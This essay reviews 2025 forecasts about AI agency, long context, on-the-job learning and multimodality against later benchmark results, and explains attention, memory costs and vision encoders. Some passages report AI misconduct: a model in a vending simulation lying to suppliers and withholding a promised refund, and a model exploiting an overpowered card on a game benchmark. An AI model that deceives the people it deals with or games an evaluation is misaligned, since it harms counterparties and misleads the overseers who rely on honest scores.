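*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) defines genuine agency as staying on target across long chains of inference, even when a task becomes far more complex than anything the model has memorised. The argument starts from the premise that a model solves a problem by retrieving the closest match from a huge store of solution templates and filling in the details. A person can instead study the problem itself, build up an understanding of it piece by piece, and keep correcting that understanding.

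In an exchange with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo early that year, Ruthenis compared the two methods to covering an irregular shape with paper cut-outs and colouring it in with a pencil. Enough cut-outs can cover the shape as closely as desired, but a more complicated outline requires more of them, while a pencil can fill any outline.

On this view, training a model on agentic tasks adds cut-outs. The model can do longer tasks, but the compute needed rises steeply, perhaps exponentially, with each extension, and the model never learns the compact general skill of staying on track. Ruthenis thought reasoning models had already shown this. They might have learned a simple procedure for reasoning productively for as long as a problem required, but each seemed to have a fixed limit, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to raise it.

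Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would not spread far beyond domains where answers are easy to check. It would turn models into reliable tools for particular tasks, but the models would fail at other tasks. Ruthenis did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but said that if it did, the other predictions might fail too.

Byrnes, replying to that post, argued that the difficulty comes from complexity rather than length. Someone who builds a company or a large program gradually learns many connected facts about it, such as who is responsible for what and which parts depend on which. None of this is on the internet, so a model can't have learned it in pretraining and has to rely on its input. Byrnes expected models to struggle more as these details accumulated, "now and forever". People take in unfamiliar detail more slowly than models over seconds or minutes, but they can keep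 learning about a situation for months.

Byrnes distinguished tasks that are merely long from tasks that depend on accumulated understanding. In his example, Alice is partway through a long task when her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable generalist who knows nothing about it. If Bob can carry on after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the task did not depend much on accumulated understanding. Byrnes thought future models would probably manage such tasks, however long, but that this ability would not be enough for AI to transform the world. The same distinction explained why models did so well in programming contests, where each problem is self-contained, and less well in large, idiosyncratic codebases.

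Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, argued in July 2025 that models were far behind at doing things, even if they had the knowledge of a graduate student. Claude had run a small vending business worse than a high-school student would have, and models still struggled with Pokémon, a children's game. He also cited METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, in which computer use was far behind mathematics and self-driving improved much more slowly than either. He concluded that models improve more slowly at tasks that require more agency. He expected overall agency to grow more slowly than exponentially, because a long project fails as soon as it requires something the agent can't do at all.

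Wyeth had already attacked the extrapolation of METR's trend line that spring in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025). He argued that the line had few points and combined ordinary pretrained models, which seemed to have levelled off at tasks of a few minutes in 2023, with reasoning models, which did better by searching for answers. Even taken at face value, the line reached month-long tasks only between late 2028 and early 2031, and he thought important new ideas usually take at least a month.

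### Replies made at the time

Kokotajlo answered Ruthenis that steady progress can be invisible until it is nearly complete. Suppose GPT-2 was four standard deviations below the average person at working reliably on its own, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two and o1 one. Anyone who tried to give these models work would have found all four useless, and might have concluded that nothing was improving. Kokotajlo expected varied practice environments to produce general agency skills. He also doubted that retrieving templates and building up an understanding were sharply different, and argued that if building up an understanding helps to solve hard problems, training on hard problems should reward it. Ruthenis suggested that pretraining might leave models so reliant on templates that later training, which used less compute, could not change this, or that the architecture might be the problem.

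Wyeth received three main replies:

- **Lack of training.** Anthropic had hardly trained Claude to play games or run shops, so it was impressive that Claude could do either at all. Reinforcement learning with tools had only begun to work in late 2024. One commenter expected the models of 2026 to give the first reasonable glimpse of what the method could do, and those of 2027 to show its limits.
- **Poor vision.** Pokémon is hard for a model that misreads the screen, whatever its ability to plan.
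- **Weak motivation.** In the shop, Claude seemed to make some bad deals knowingly because customers asked for them.

Wyeth was not persuaded. Companies had been talking about agents for years, and he thought a general agent should be judged on tasks it had not practised, whereas pretraining data was full of material about Pokémon. On motivation, he counted resistance to manipulation as part of agency, because an agent that reasons for a long time must avoid being fooled by its own bad arguments as well as other people's. He also complained that the excuses supported each other. People said a model failed because it didn't care about the task, and that it behaved well because it wasn't yet capable enough to misbehave.

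That complaint is partly fair, but the replies can be tested. If agents failed for lack of practice, they should improve quickly on the kinds of tasks laboratories train them to do. If they failed because of poor vision, they should do much better when the same task is presented as text. Neither change should help for long if there is a deep limit on agency.

### The shop and the video game

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month as an experiment. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. By December 2025, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs, it was mostly profitable, though staff could still talk the agent into foolish deals.

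Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and it lied to suppliers and withheld a refund it had promised a customer. This fits the reply about motivation better than Wyeth's reading. Claude's generosity in 2025 looks more like the habits of an obliging assistant than an inability to pursue profit, since a model with different instructions and more training behaved very differently. But unlike the office experiment, the simulation has a clear score and no staff trying to trick the shopkeeper.

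Pokémon is harder to interpret because so much depends on the harness. Wyeth objected that no model had finished the game with a fixed harness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 813 hours, but the developer kept changing the harness during the run. A second run, with a fixed harness, took about 406 hours, while a person can finish the game in a few dozen. The second run meets Wyeth's condition, but its harness was made for the game and gave the model information about the map that a child would get by looking at the screen.

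A harness that stores the map and keeps notes on the goal supplies some of the agency the test was meant to measure, so a completed game shows what the model and the harness can do together. Around the end of 2025, Wyeth still considered games like this the biggest weakness of language models, but he had come to think the cause might be perception, or simply what laboratories chose to train. The poor results on the board game Earthborne Rangers in July 2026 suggest that unfamiliar games remain difficult even for much stronger models.

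Results on long software tasks changed the most. Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR that tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program. Epoch AI and METR believe one of the tasks would take a person between two and 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed it in 14 hours for $251. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is between about 37 cents and $3.14 per hour of human work. Models still could not solve the hardest tasks.

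Agents have also become better at producing code that people would accept. In 2025, METR's reviewers examined four code changes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed the automatic tests, and found that none were fit to use as they stood. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would merge about half of the changes by more recent agents that passed such tests. The two studies used different tasks, and the first covered only four changes, but going from none to about half is still a substantial improvement. Passing the tests remains a poor guide to whether the work is finished, since maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass.

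### Wyeth's bet with Kokotajlo

Wyeth had expected progress to stall at tasks of somewhere between four and 16 hours, and he said that horizons beyond that range on realistic software tasks would change his mind. He offered to bet against the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo, its lead author, accepted, and they bet on whether a model would reach a time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's tests by 2027.

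A small prediction market on the bet favoured Kokotajlo. Ruthenis also favoured him, sharing Wyeth's doubts about agency but thinking a model could reach eight hours by retrieving a longer template. Ruthenis suspected that Wyeth was relying on intuitions about people, who would need to build a new understanding of a problem to work on it for that long.

In December 2025 Wyeth wrote that he increasingly trusted METR's trend to continue in the short to medium term and that he might lose his bet with Kokotajlo. Two months later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it later corrected to about 12. Wyeth conceded, saying he had expected for a couple of months to lose but was still surprised by the score. He added that he and Kokotajlo had both hoped he would win, because they feared what faster progress would bring. Kokotajlo asked him to pay the money to GiveDirectly,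 a charity that gives cash to people in poverty.

One commenter dismissed the Opus 4.6 result as noise from a test that the best models had nearly saturated. Some doubt was reasonable, because METR's wide 95% interval reached well below eight hours. Later models passed 16 hours, which removed that doubt.

Wyeth changed his views more than the bet required. He now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he still gave some weight to very long ones. He had underestimated how far reasoning models would scale, and had doubted that the techniques behind text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning. He also suspected that optimism had kept him from seeing the laboratories as competent opponents who could overcome the obstacles he was counting on. He wrote in a note added to his 2025 post on METR's trend that he seemed to have been wrong, and he began moving towards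 research that could produce results sooner.

Kokotajlo's forecasts had also changed direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over about three months. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Opus 4.6 result was among the new data behind the change.

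### What is left of Wyeth's argument

The predicted stall did not happen, at least in software. Wyeth also made the broader claim that improvement slows as tasks require more agency. That claim was weaker than it looked even when he made it, because in METR's comparison computer use was far behind software but improved about as fast.

Self-driving did improve more slowly. Wyeth considered it the most agentic domain, but that is debatable. A driver has to perceive the road and react with extreme reliability, but a journey involves fairly few steps that build on each other. If agency means carrying out a long task, debugging a large program is a closer example. Nobody has measured how much agency each task requires independently of how well models do at it, so the claimed relationship between the two remains untested.

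His point about bottlenecks has held up better. Suppose a job requires two abilities, and the shorter of their two horizons limits how long an agent can work. One ability doubles its horizon every four months, or three times a year. The other starts 100 times ahead but doubles only 0.6 times a year, METR's rate for self-driving. The faster ability catches up after *t* years, where

3t − 0.6t = log₂ 100, so t ≈ 2.8.

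For almost three years, the agent's horizon on the whole job grows eightfold a year. After that it grows only about 1.5-fold a year, because the slower-improving ability has become the limit. Growth is still exponential, contrary to what Wyeth expected, unless some necessary ability stops improving altogether. But several years of fast progress in software do not rule out a sharp slowdown in jobs that also depend on abilities such as perception or handling objects.

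### What is left of Ruthenis's argument

If the compute needed grew exponentially with the length of the task, each tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of hours to the horizon. With compute growing by a constant factor each year, the horizon would rise in a straight line. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon rose by about three and a half hours between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, then by about eight more hours in the six months to Opus 4.6. METR's latest estimate implies that the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, while effective compute grows about twelvefold. On those figures, the horizon has grown almost in proportion to effective compute.

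That makes the exponential version of the claim very hard to defend for software, though a milder version could still be right. Part of the recent growth in horizons came from raising reinforcement learning from a tiny share of training compute to the majority, which laboratories can do only once. If horizons grow much more slowly now that this shift is over, Ruthenis will have been right that each extension takes a lot of resources, but wrong about how soon that would matter.

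The prediction about easily checked domains has held up in a narrower form. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2026 that horizons were around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and thought a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had expected a factor of about four. He estimated that horizons on typical internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. METR also found that models show weaker judgement where feedback is slow, which fits this pattern.

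Ruthenis also predicted that reinforcement learning would bring little meaningful improvement outside checkable work. But agents have become considerably better at OpenAI's real research tasks and at writing code that maintainers accept, both of which automatic tests only partly capture. Some of this improvement may come from better pretraining or from people choosing more suitable tasks, so it doesn't prove that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

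Progress in mathematics has also triggered Ruthenis's exception. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 goes far beyond what *A Bear Case* anticipated, although AI has not solved every open problem. By the forecast's own terms, the rest of it deserves less confidence than in March 2025.

The central claim, that models lack a compact general skill of staying on track, is still untested. Ruthenis proposed a test in the exchange with Kokotajlo. A model would pass if it could solve ever more complex research problems as it worked for longer, with no apparent limit and hardly any extra human attention. Working for longer would also have to help much more than running many copies side by side. Jorgensen and colleagues found that long runs had an advantage on agentic tasks, which partly meets this last condition, but the returns diminished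 steadily and the tasks were not open-ended research.

By the summer of 2025 Ruthenis had also made the claim harder to refute. Ruthenis wrote that even models with a horizon of more than a year might only solve problems resembling those people had already solved. This protects the argument from METR's results but removes one of its main practical uses, because a system that could do any familiar year-long task would transform a great deal of work whether or not it had the general skill. Ruthenis still gave this view around an 80% chance of being right, and there is no sign of a retraction like Wyeth's.

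### What is left of Byrnes's argument

Wyeth's lost bet did little to weaken Byrnes's argument. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled newcomer, so every task in the suite starts with someone in the position of Byrnes's Bob. MirrorCode has a similar limitation, because the program to be copied determines what the result should do and a newcomer can consult it at any time. Models have become good at long tasks of this kind, as Byrnes had said they probably would.

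Kokotajlo's side of the debate had already argued in 2025 that such tasks might be enough to speed up AI research considerably. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic suggests this was right. Byrnes could be right about what models lack and still have underestimated how much they would accomplish without it, particularly if companies reorganise work so that a newcomer can take over at any point.

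Ruthenis doubted that work could be reorganised so easily. Even when a task could in principle be handed over with a page of notes, the person doing it may not know which details to include, because choosing them already requires a good understanding of the whole. Cotra later raised similar doubts about dividing long projects among teams of agents.

The best available evidence comes from work inside AI companies, where agents deal with private code, unwritten customs and half-finished experiments. OpenAI's figures implied a far shorter horizon on such work than on METR's tests, as Byrnes would have predicted. But the figures improved quickly between March and October 2026, even though none of that private detail was on the internet. For now, the gap looks more like a lag than a permanent barrier. The evidence is indirect, though, because missing permissions, vague requests and demanding reviewers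 could all produce the same gap.

Researchers could test Byrnes's argument directly by having people and agents work on the same unfamiliar project for several months, replacing some of each with newcomers partway through, and comparing how much progress each group loses. If experienced people do much better than their replacements but experienced agents do not, Byrnes is right about what is missing. METR's time horizons can't show this because they don't measure how much a worker gains from having been on a project since the beginning.

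Byrnes still holds the underlying view. He has since written that he does not believe developers can turn the later stages of a language model's training into real continual learning.

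## Long context and learning on the job

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights once they release it. Whatever a deployed agent learns about a project therefore has to fit into its context, the input the model receives each time it runs. In 2025 Erdil thought long context might be solved before agency, but "long context" covers several abilities that have improved at very different speeds.

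### How attention works and what it costs

A model reads its context through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and a closer match gives a token more influence. The output for token *i* is a weighted average of the values:

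**o**ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₘ / √d)

Both sums run from the first token to token *i*, and *d* is the length of each key. For example, when the model reads "it" in a bug report, the average may draw mostly on a file name that appeared twenty pages earlier.

A context of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons between tokens. That is 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million, so 100 times as much text takes 10,000 times as many. The model repeats these comparisons in every layer, usually in many parallel attention heads.

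Memory grows more slowly. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software that runs the model stores them and adds one set per new token. Take a model with 64 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number. Each token then needs

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens need about 262 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so one user's context would fill more than three of them and leave no room for the model itself.

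Developers have several ways to reduce these costs:

- Attention heads can share keys and values. The example already assumes this. With 64 heads and a separate set for each, a million tokens would need 2.1 TB.
- The software can store each number in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts 262 GB to about 66 GB but makes the numbers less exact.
- Most layers can look back only a short way. If 48 of the 64 layers cover just the latest 4,096 tokens, memory also drops to about 66 GB, or to 17 GB with four-bit storage.
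- Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. This saves computation, but the selection can leave out a token that matters.
- Some models replace the growing store with a fixed amount of memory and update it after every token. The cost per token then stops rising, but new material gradually displaces old details.

### Finding a planted fact

The simplest test of long context is the needle in a haystack, in which researchers insert a sentence into a long text and ask a model about it. Leading models answer correctly almost every time, which according to *SCOUT* (2026) creates the illusion that long context is solved.

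OpenAI's MRCR test is harder. A long artificial conversation contains up to eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. In 2025 Epoch AI cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1% on an MRCR test as a sign that AI could quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on the eight-request version for contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. Astra has saturated the test at most lengths and nearly saturated it at the longest. RULER, for years a standard long-context test, is also largely saturated, as *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes.

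### Combining scattered facts

Models do worse when the answer depends on many parts of the text. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2. At a million tokens, Gemini's score fell to 50.7, which was still far ahead of the other models tested at that length.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found that every model it tested was worse at combining information across documents than at extracting it from one. An advertised context length can also be misleading. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored 70.9% at 128,000 tokens but only 26.6% at 200,000, although it officially supports both.

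Length is only part of what makes long-context tasks difficult. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points in a network. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that at a million tokens Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on listing the points that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 on following links outwards step by step. The context was equally long, so the extra steps probably account for most of the difference. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Frontier models did quite well on several of the easier versions, but their performance collapsed as the difficulty rose.

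| Test and model | Shorter context | Longest context |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| MRCR, GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to 1 million) |
| CorpusQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 (128,000) | 50.7 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, step by step, Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, step by step, Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

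Scores from different tests aren't comparable, but within each test, newer models' scores drop less as the context grows. None of the scores for combining facts at a million tokens is close to saturation. MRCR is the only long-context test in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, so the announcement doesn't show whether Astra combines facts as well as it finds them.

### Keeping up with a changing project

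In all these tests, the text stays the same while the model works on it, but an agent's context keeps growing, and parts of it go out of date. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the descriptions of an agent's tools can take up nearly 64,000 tokens before any work begins, and the session can double that. It concludes that scores on static tests don't directly reflect how models behave as agents.

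*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents get better at a job as they do it. In one of six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase was verified. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, some tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned.

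The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its context. It learned most in sales forecasting and monitoring radio channels, and hardly at all in poker, disease studies or work on a shared codebase. Agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong.

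The codebase result is the most relevant to Byrnes's point about interlocking details, and it supports him. But each task consisted of only tens of problems in sequence, and the study came out in June 2026, before the strongest current models.

Frontier models have started to improve with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models had not improved even though they could take notes, and that an expert's strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and that other frontier models gained two to three.

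Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets a player bypass much of the planning that the test is meant to measure. The July result no longer describes the best models, though five objectives out of 21 is still a modest result after eight practice games.

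### How agents manage without perfect long context

When an agent's context fills up, the harness usually has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and the next summary can only draw on what the last one kept. If each summary keeps 95% of the details that will matter later, about 60% remain after ten summaries.

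OpenAI introduced an alternative for Astra in Codex. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context to the next, and it can search the full text of earlier contexts, so it can still find a test result that it left out of its notes. But it needs some cue to search, and if its notes don't include why it rejected an approach, it may not look for the reason.

How much notes help an agent depends on how well the model writes them. An outside audit of Epoch AI's board-game test found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes rather than long-term strategy. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 22.3% of the possible improvement over a common baseline when it had its full history, but only 3.5% when it relied on a notepad. They conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full history. That conclusion is slightly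 too broad, since one such system, Mem0, matched the full history on gain when both used GPT-5.4.

Keeping more context doesn't always help. On the board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness compacted its context at 250,000 tokens rather than when it was nearly full, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games by playing them. Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's, at $19,000. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

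An agent can also give parts of a long document to other agents. *Trained Agentic Context Management* trained a fairly small model to work this way, with at most 8,000 tokens per agent. It compared the model with GPT-5.4, which received each document whole, on questions that required adding up information from across the document. The small model did worse on short documents but matched GPT-5.4 on those above 40,000 tokens. Counting divides easily because each agent can report a subtotal. The planning game that Kim and colleagues tested did not divide easily, and all their teams of agents did worse on it than a single agent.

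### The argument about learning on the job

Patel (June 2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that no amount of note-taking would replace the way people learn at work. He imagined a music teacher who lets a pupil play the saxophone once, sends her away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next pupil. Nobody learns the saxophone by reading instructions, however good they become, yet users can teach a model only by rewriting its prompt.

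Patel had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the results about five out of ten. His human editors had become very good because they kept noticing small things about what worked for his audience. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the next one improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it.

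He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that AI companies were paying for environments to train models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that if they wouldn't, human-level AI was not close. He gave the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Researchers could easily train a model to do this, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training pipeline for each of the hundreds of similar small judgements in every job.

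The dilemma is weaker than the example. A company might teach a model common tools in advance because training it once is cheaper than having millions of users each teach it the same thing. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but he argues that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. His argument is much harder to answer for that kind of knowledge.

The most direct reply came from the newsletter Interconnects, which called learning on the job "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Hardly anyone has put all the documents, messages and past decisions behind their job into a form that a model can read. Everything published on Interconnects would come to about 500,000 tokens, which already fits in some models' contexts. The newsletter argues that more context, better retrieval and more computation will make AI systems indistinguishable from ones that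 learn continually, even if they don't learn as people do. It expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader suggested two more ways for models to learn on the job. The first was to combine note-taking with the varied practice that Mechanize's founders had called for. In the second, a company running thousands of copies of a model would pool their experience, build practice environments for whatever they did badly and retrain the model. The copies might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner. This would not work for tasks that can't be tried a thousand times, such as winning a war.

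Patel and Interconnects agree that models learn within a session, but disagree about whether records can preserve enough of that learning after the session ends. For short, unfamiliar tasks, the evidence from 2026 favours Interconnects. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve new games, which a model unable to learn from experience would not do. OpenAI says Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

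Patel's own examples differ because they involve months with one employer and feedback that is partly a matter of taste. No benchmark described here lasts that long. Experienced workers also know things that were never written down. In discussing email, Epoch AI observed that an AI can't follow up on an unrecorded conversation about a project. More recording would solve that problem without any new kind of learning, but it would not teach a model what an editor finds funny.

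### Changing the weights during use

Models have knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in their context, but nothing passes from the context to the weights, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts it. Test-time training is meant to change this by having the model treat the text it is reading as more pretraining data and adjust some of its weights before continuing. Because the weights stay the same size however long the text is, this could also reduce the memory that long context requires.

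*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes TTT-E2E, a version that absorbs a growing context in this way. The method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates only one existing matrix in each of the model's blocks, so developers can add it without retraining a model from scratch. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that found 87 papers on updating models during use, describes other systems with a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into long-term weights.

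An update is useful only if the model keeps what it learned and its other behaviour doesn't change. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested these requirements separately. Small add-on weights learned the new facts in all six selected settings, but learning a fact did not guarantee that the model would retain it or that unrelated behaviour would be unaffected. ROME, a method that edits facts directly in the weights, retained its edits in all 13 settings but disturbed unrelated behaviour in every one. An employee with this problem would learn one client's new address and then give wrong answers about other clients. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

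Even a continual learning method that worked perfectly would create a practical problem. Companies test a model, review its security and sometimes get outside approval before they rely on it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is that it invalidates these checks, because they apply only to the weights as they were before the update.

In November 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters examined its graded answers to mathematics problems and edited its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. But the model had an answer key, and Patel's editors don't have one.

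Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. That looks premature for methods that update a model's weights. Asawa and colleagues tested no such method, so they could not say whether updating the weights would work better on realistic tasks than keeping the full history in context.

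### Whether long context came before agency

Large contexts came before reliable agents. Claude and Gemini could take in a million tokens in 2025, when agents still got stuck on ordinary websites. Using all of that text reliably came later. GPT-5.6 Sol, still a leading model in August 2026, scored only 73.8% at finding the right passage in the longest contexts. By then coding agents had been working well for more than half a year, and their time horizons on METR's tests had passed 12 hours. Long software tasks did not require solving long context first, because the agents could use summaries, files and tests they could run again.

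Agency and long context also improved for some of the same reasons. An agent on a long task has to decide what to write down, when to look something up and which old beliefs to drop. These skills are as much a part of agency as of long context. Epoch AI found that more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. Long context has therefore advanced mostly as part of agency since the middle of 2025.

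Erdil's guess is right about the size of the context. It is also right about looking things up in that context, if the comparison is with agency across all kinds of work. But it is wrong if long context includes learning a job over months.

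## Multimodality: images, video and computer screens

Erdil's other guess for the next advance was genuine multimodality. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is still uneven, as models that can help prove famous theorems sometimes fail to count how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. These errors also matter for agency, because most office software was built for people who look at a screen.

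### How a picture becomes tokens

A language model works on lists of numbers, one list per token. It looks up the list for each piece of text in a table. For a picture, many models use a separate network, the vision encoder. In one common design, the process goes like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture if it is over a size limit, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide.
2. The encoder turns the colours of each patch into a list of numbers, adds the patch's position and uses attention to combine information from different patches.
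3. It merges every block of two by two patches into one token, which covers 28 × 28 pixels.
4. A final layer converts these tokens into the format of text tokens, and the language model reads both together.

A picture W pixels wide and H pixels high therefore becomes about W × H / 28² tokens. An ordinary screenshot of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels takes about 2,600 tokens, about the same as four or five pages of text. A screenshot with twice the width and height takes about 10,600, unless the software first halves both dimensions. Halving them shrinks letters 12 pixels high to six, and a 3 may then look like an 8.

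The encoder can also lose detail, even when a token has enough room to hold it. A block of 28 × 28 pixels contains 2,352 colour values, and a token is often a list of several thousand numbers. Which details survive depends on how the encoder was trained. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with their captions, and a caption like "coffee mugs on a café table" doesn't mention which mugs are steaming, so this training does little to preserve that detail.

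Once a detail is missing from the tokens, further reasoning in text can't bring it back. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality:

I(picture; answer) ≤ I(picture; tokens)

Here I is the amount of information that one variable carries about another. The inequality holds as long as the model computes its answer from the tokens and the question alone. If two pictures produce identical tokens, the model cannot tell them apart, however long it reasons.

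Reasoning still helps when the tokens contain the detail but the model overlooked it at first, for example because it didn't check the mugs one by one. A model with tools can also crop the original picture and look again. If the crop covers a quarter of the width and a quarter of the height, and the software enlarges it to full size, that area gets 16 times as many tokens as before. But the model first has to suspect that it missed something, which is already a matter of agency.

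### Video, and making pictures

Video uses so many tokens that developers usually sample a few frames and encode each one in less detail. At one frame a second and 260 tokens a frame, an hour of video takes 936,000 tokens, which nearly fills a million-token context. At the detail of the screenshot above, the same hour would take 9.5 million. A cinema film has 24 frames a second, so sampling one frame a second discards 23 out of every 24. An event that lasts a fifth of a second has a one in five chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

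Sampling frames does little harm to a model's answers about what happens in a video, which may be why METR found in 2025 that such questions were hardly more difficult when the relevant footage was longer. It does more harm to work that depends on exact timing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, sound or 3D models. GPT-5.5 earned 47.0% of the available credit on them, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 44.0%. In a video-editing task, agents worked out the edit from still frames and lost the structure of the timeline and the timing of the transitions.

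Producing pictures is a different problem, and the usual method is different too. In diffusion, the training procedure takes a captioned picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ sets how much of the picture remains. A network receives the noisy picture and the caption, estimates the noise, and learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise, ε. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by a caption.

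The training procedure adds the noise, so the right answer is known for every example, just as the next word is known when training a language model. Image generators trained this way improved quickly, and by 2025 video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were making convincing-looking short clips. But a generator can produce any plausible arrangement of mugs, while a model answering a question about an image has to report the actual one.

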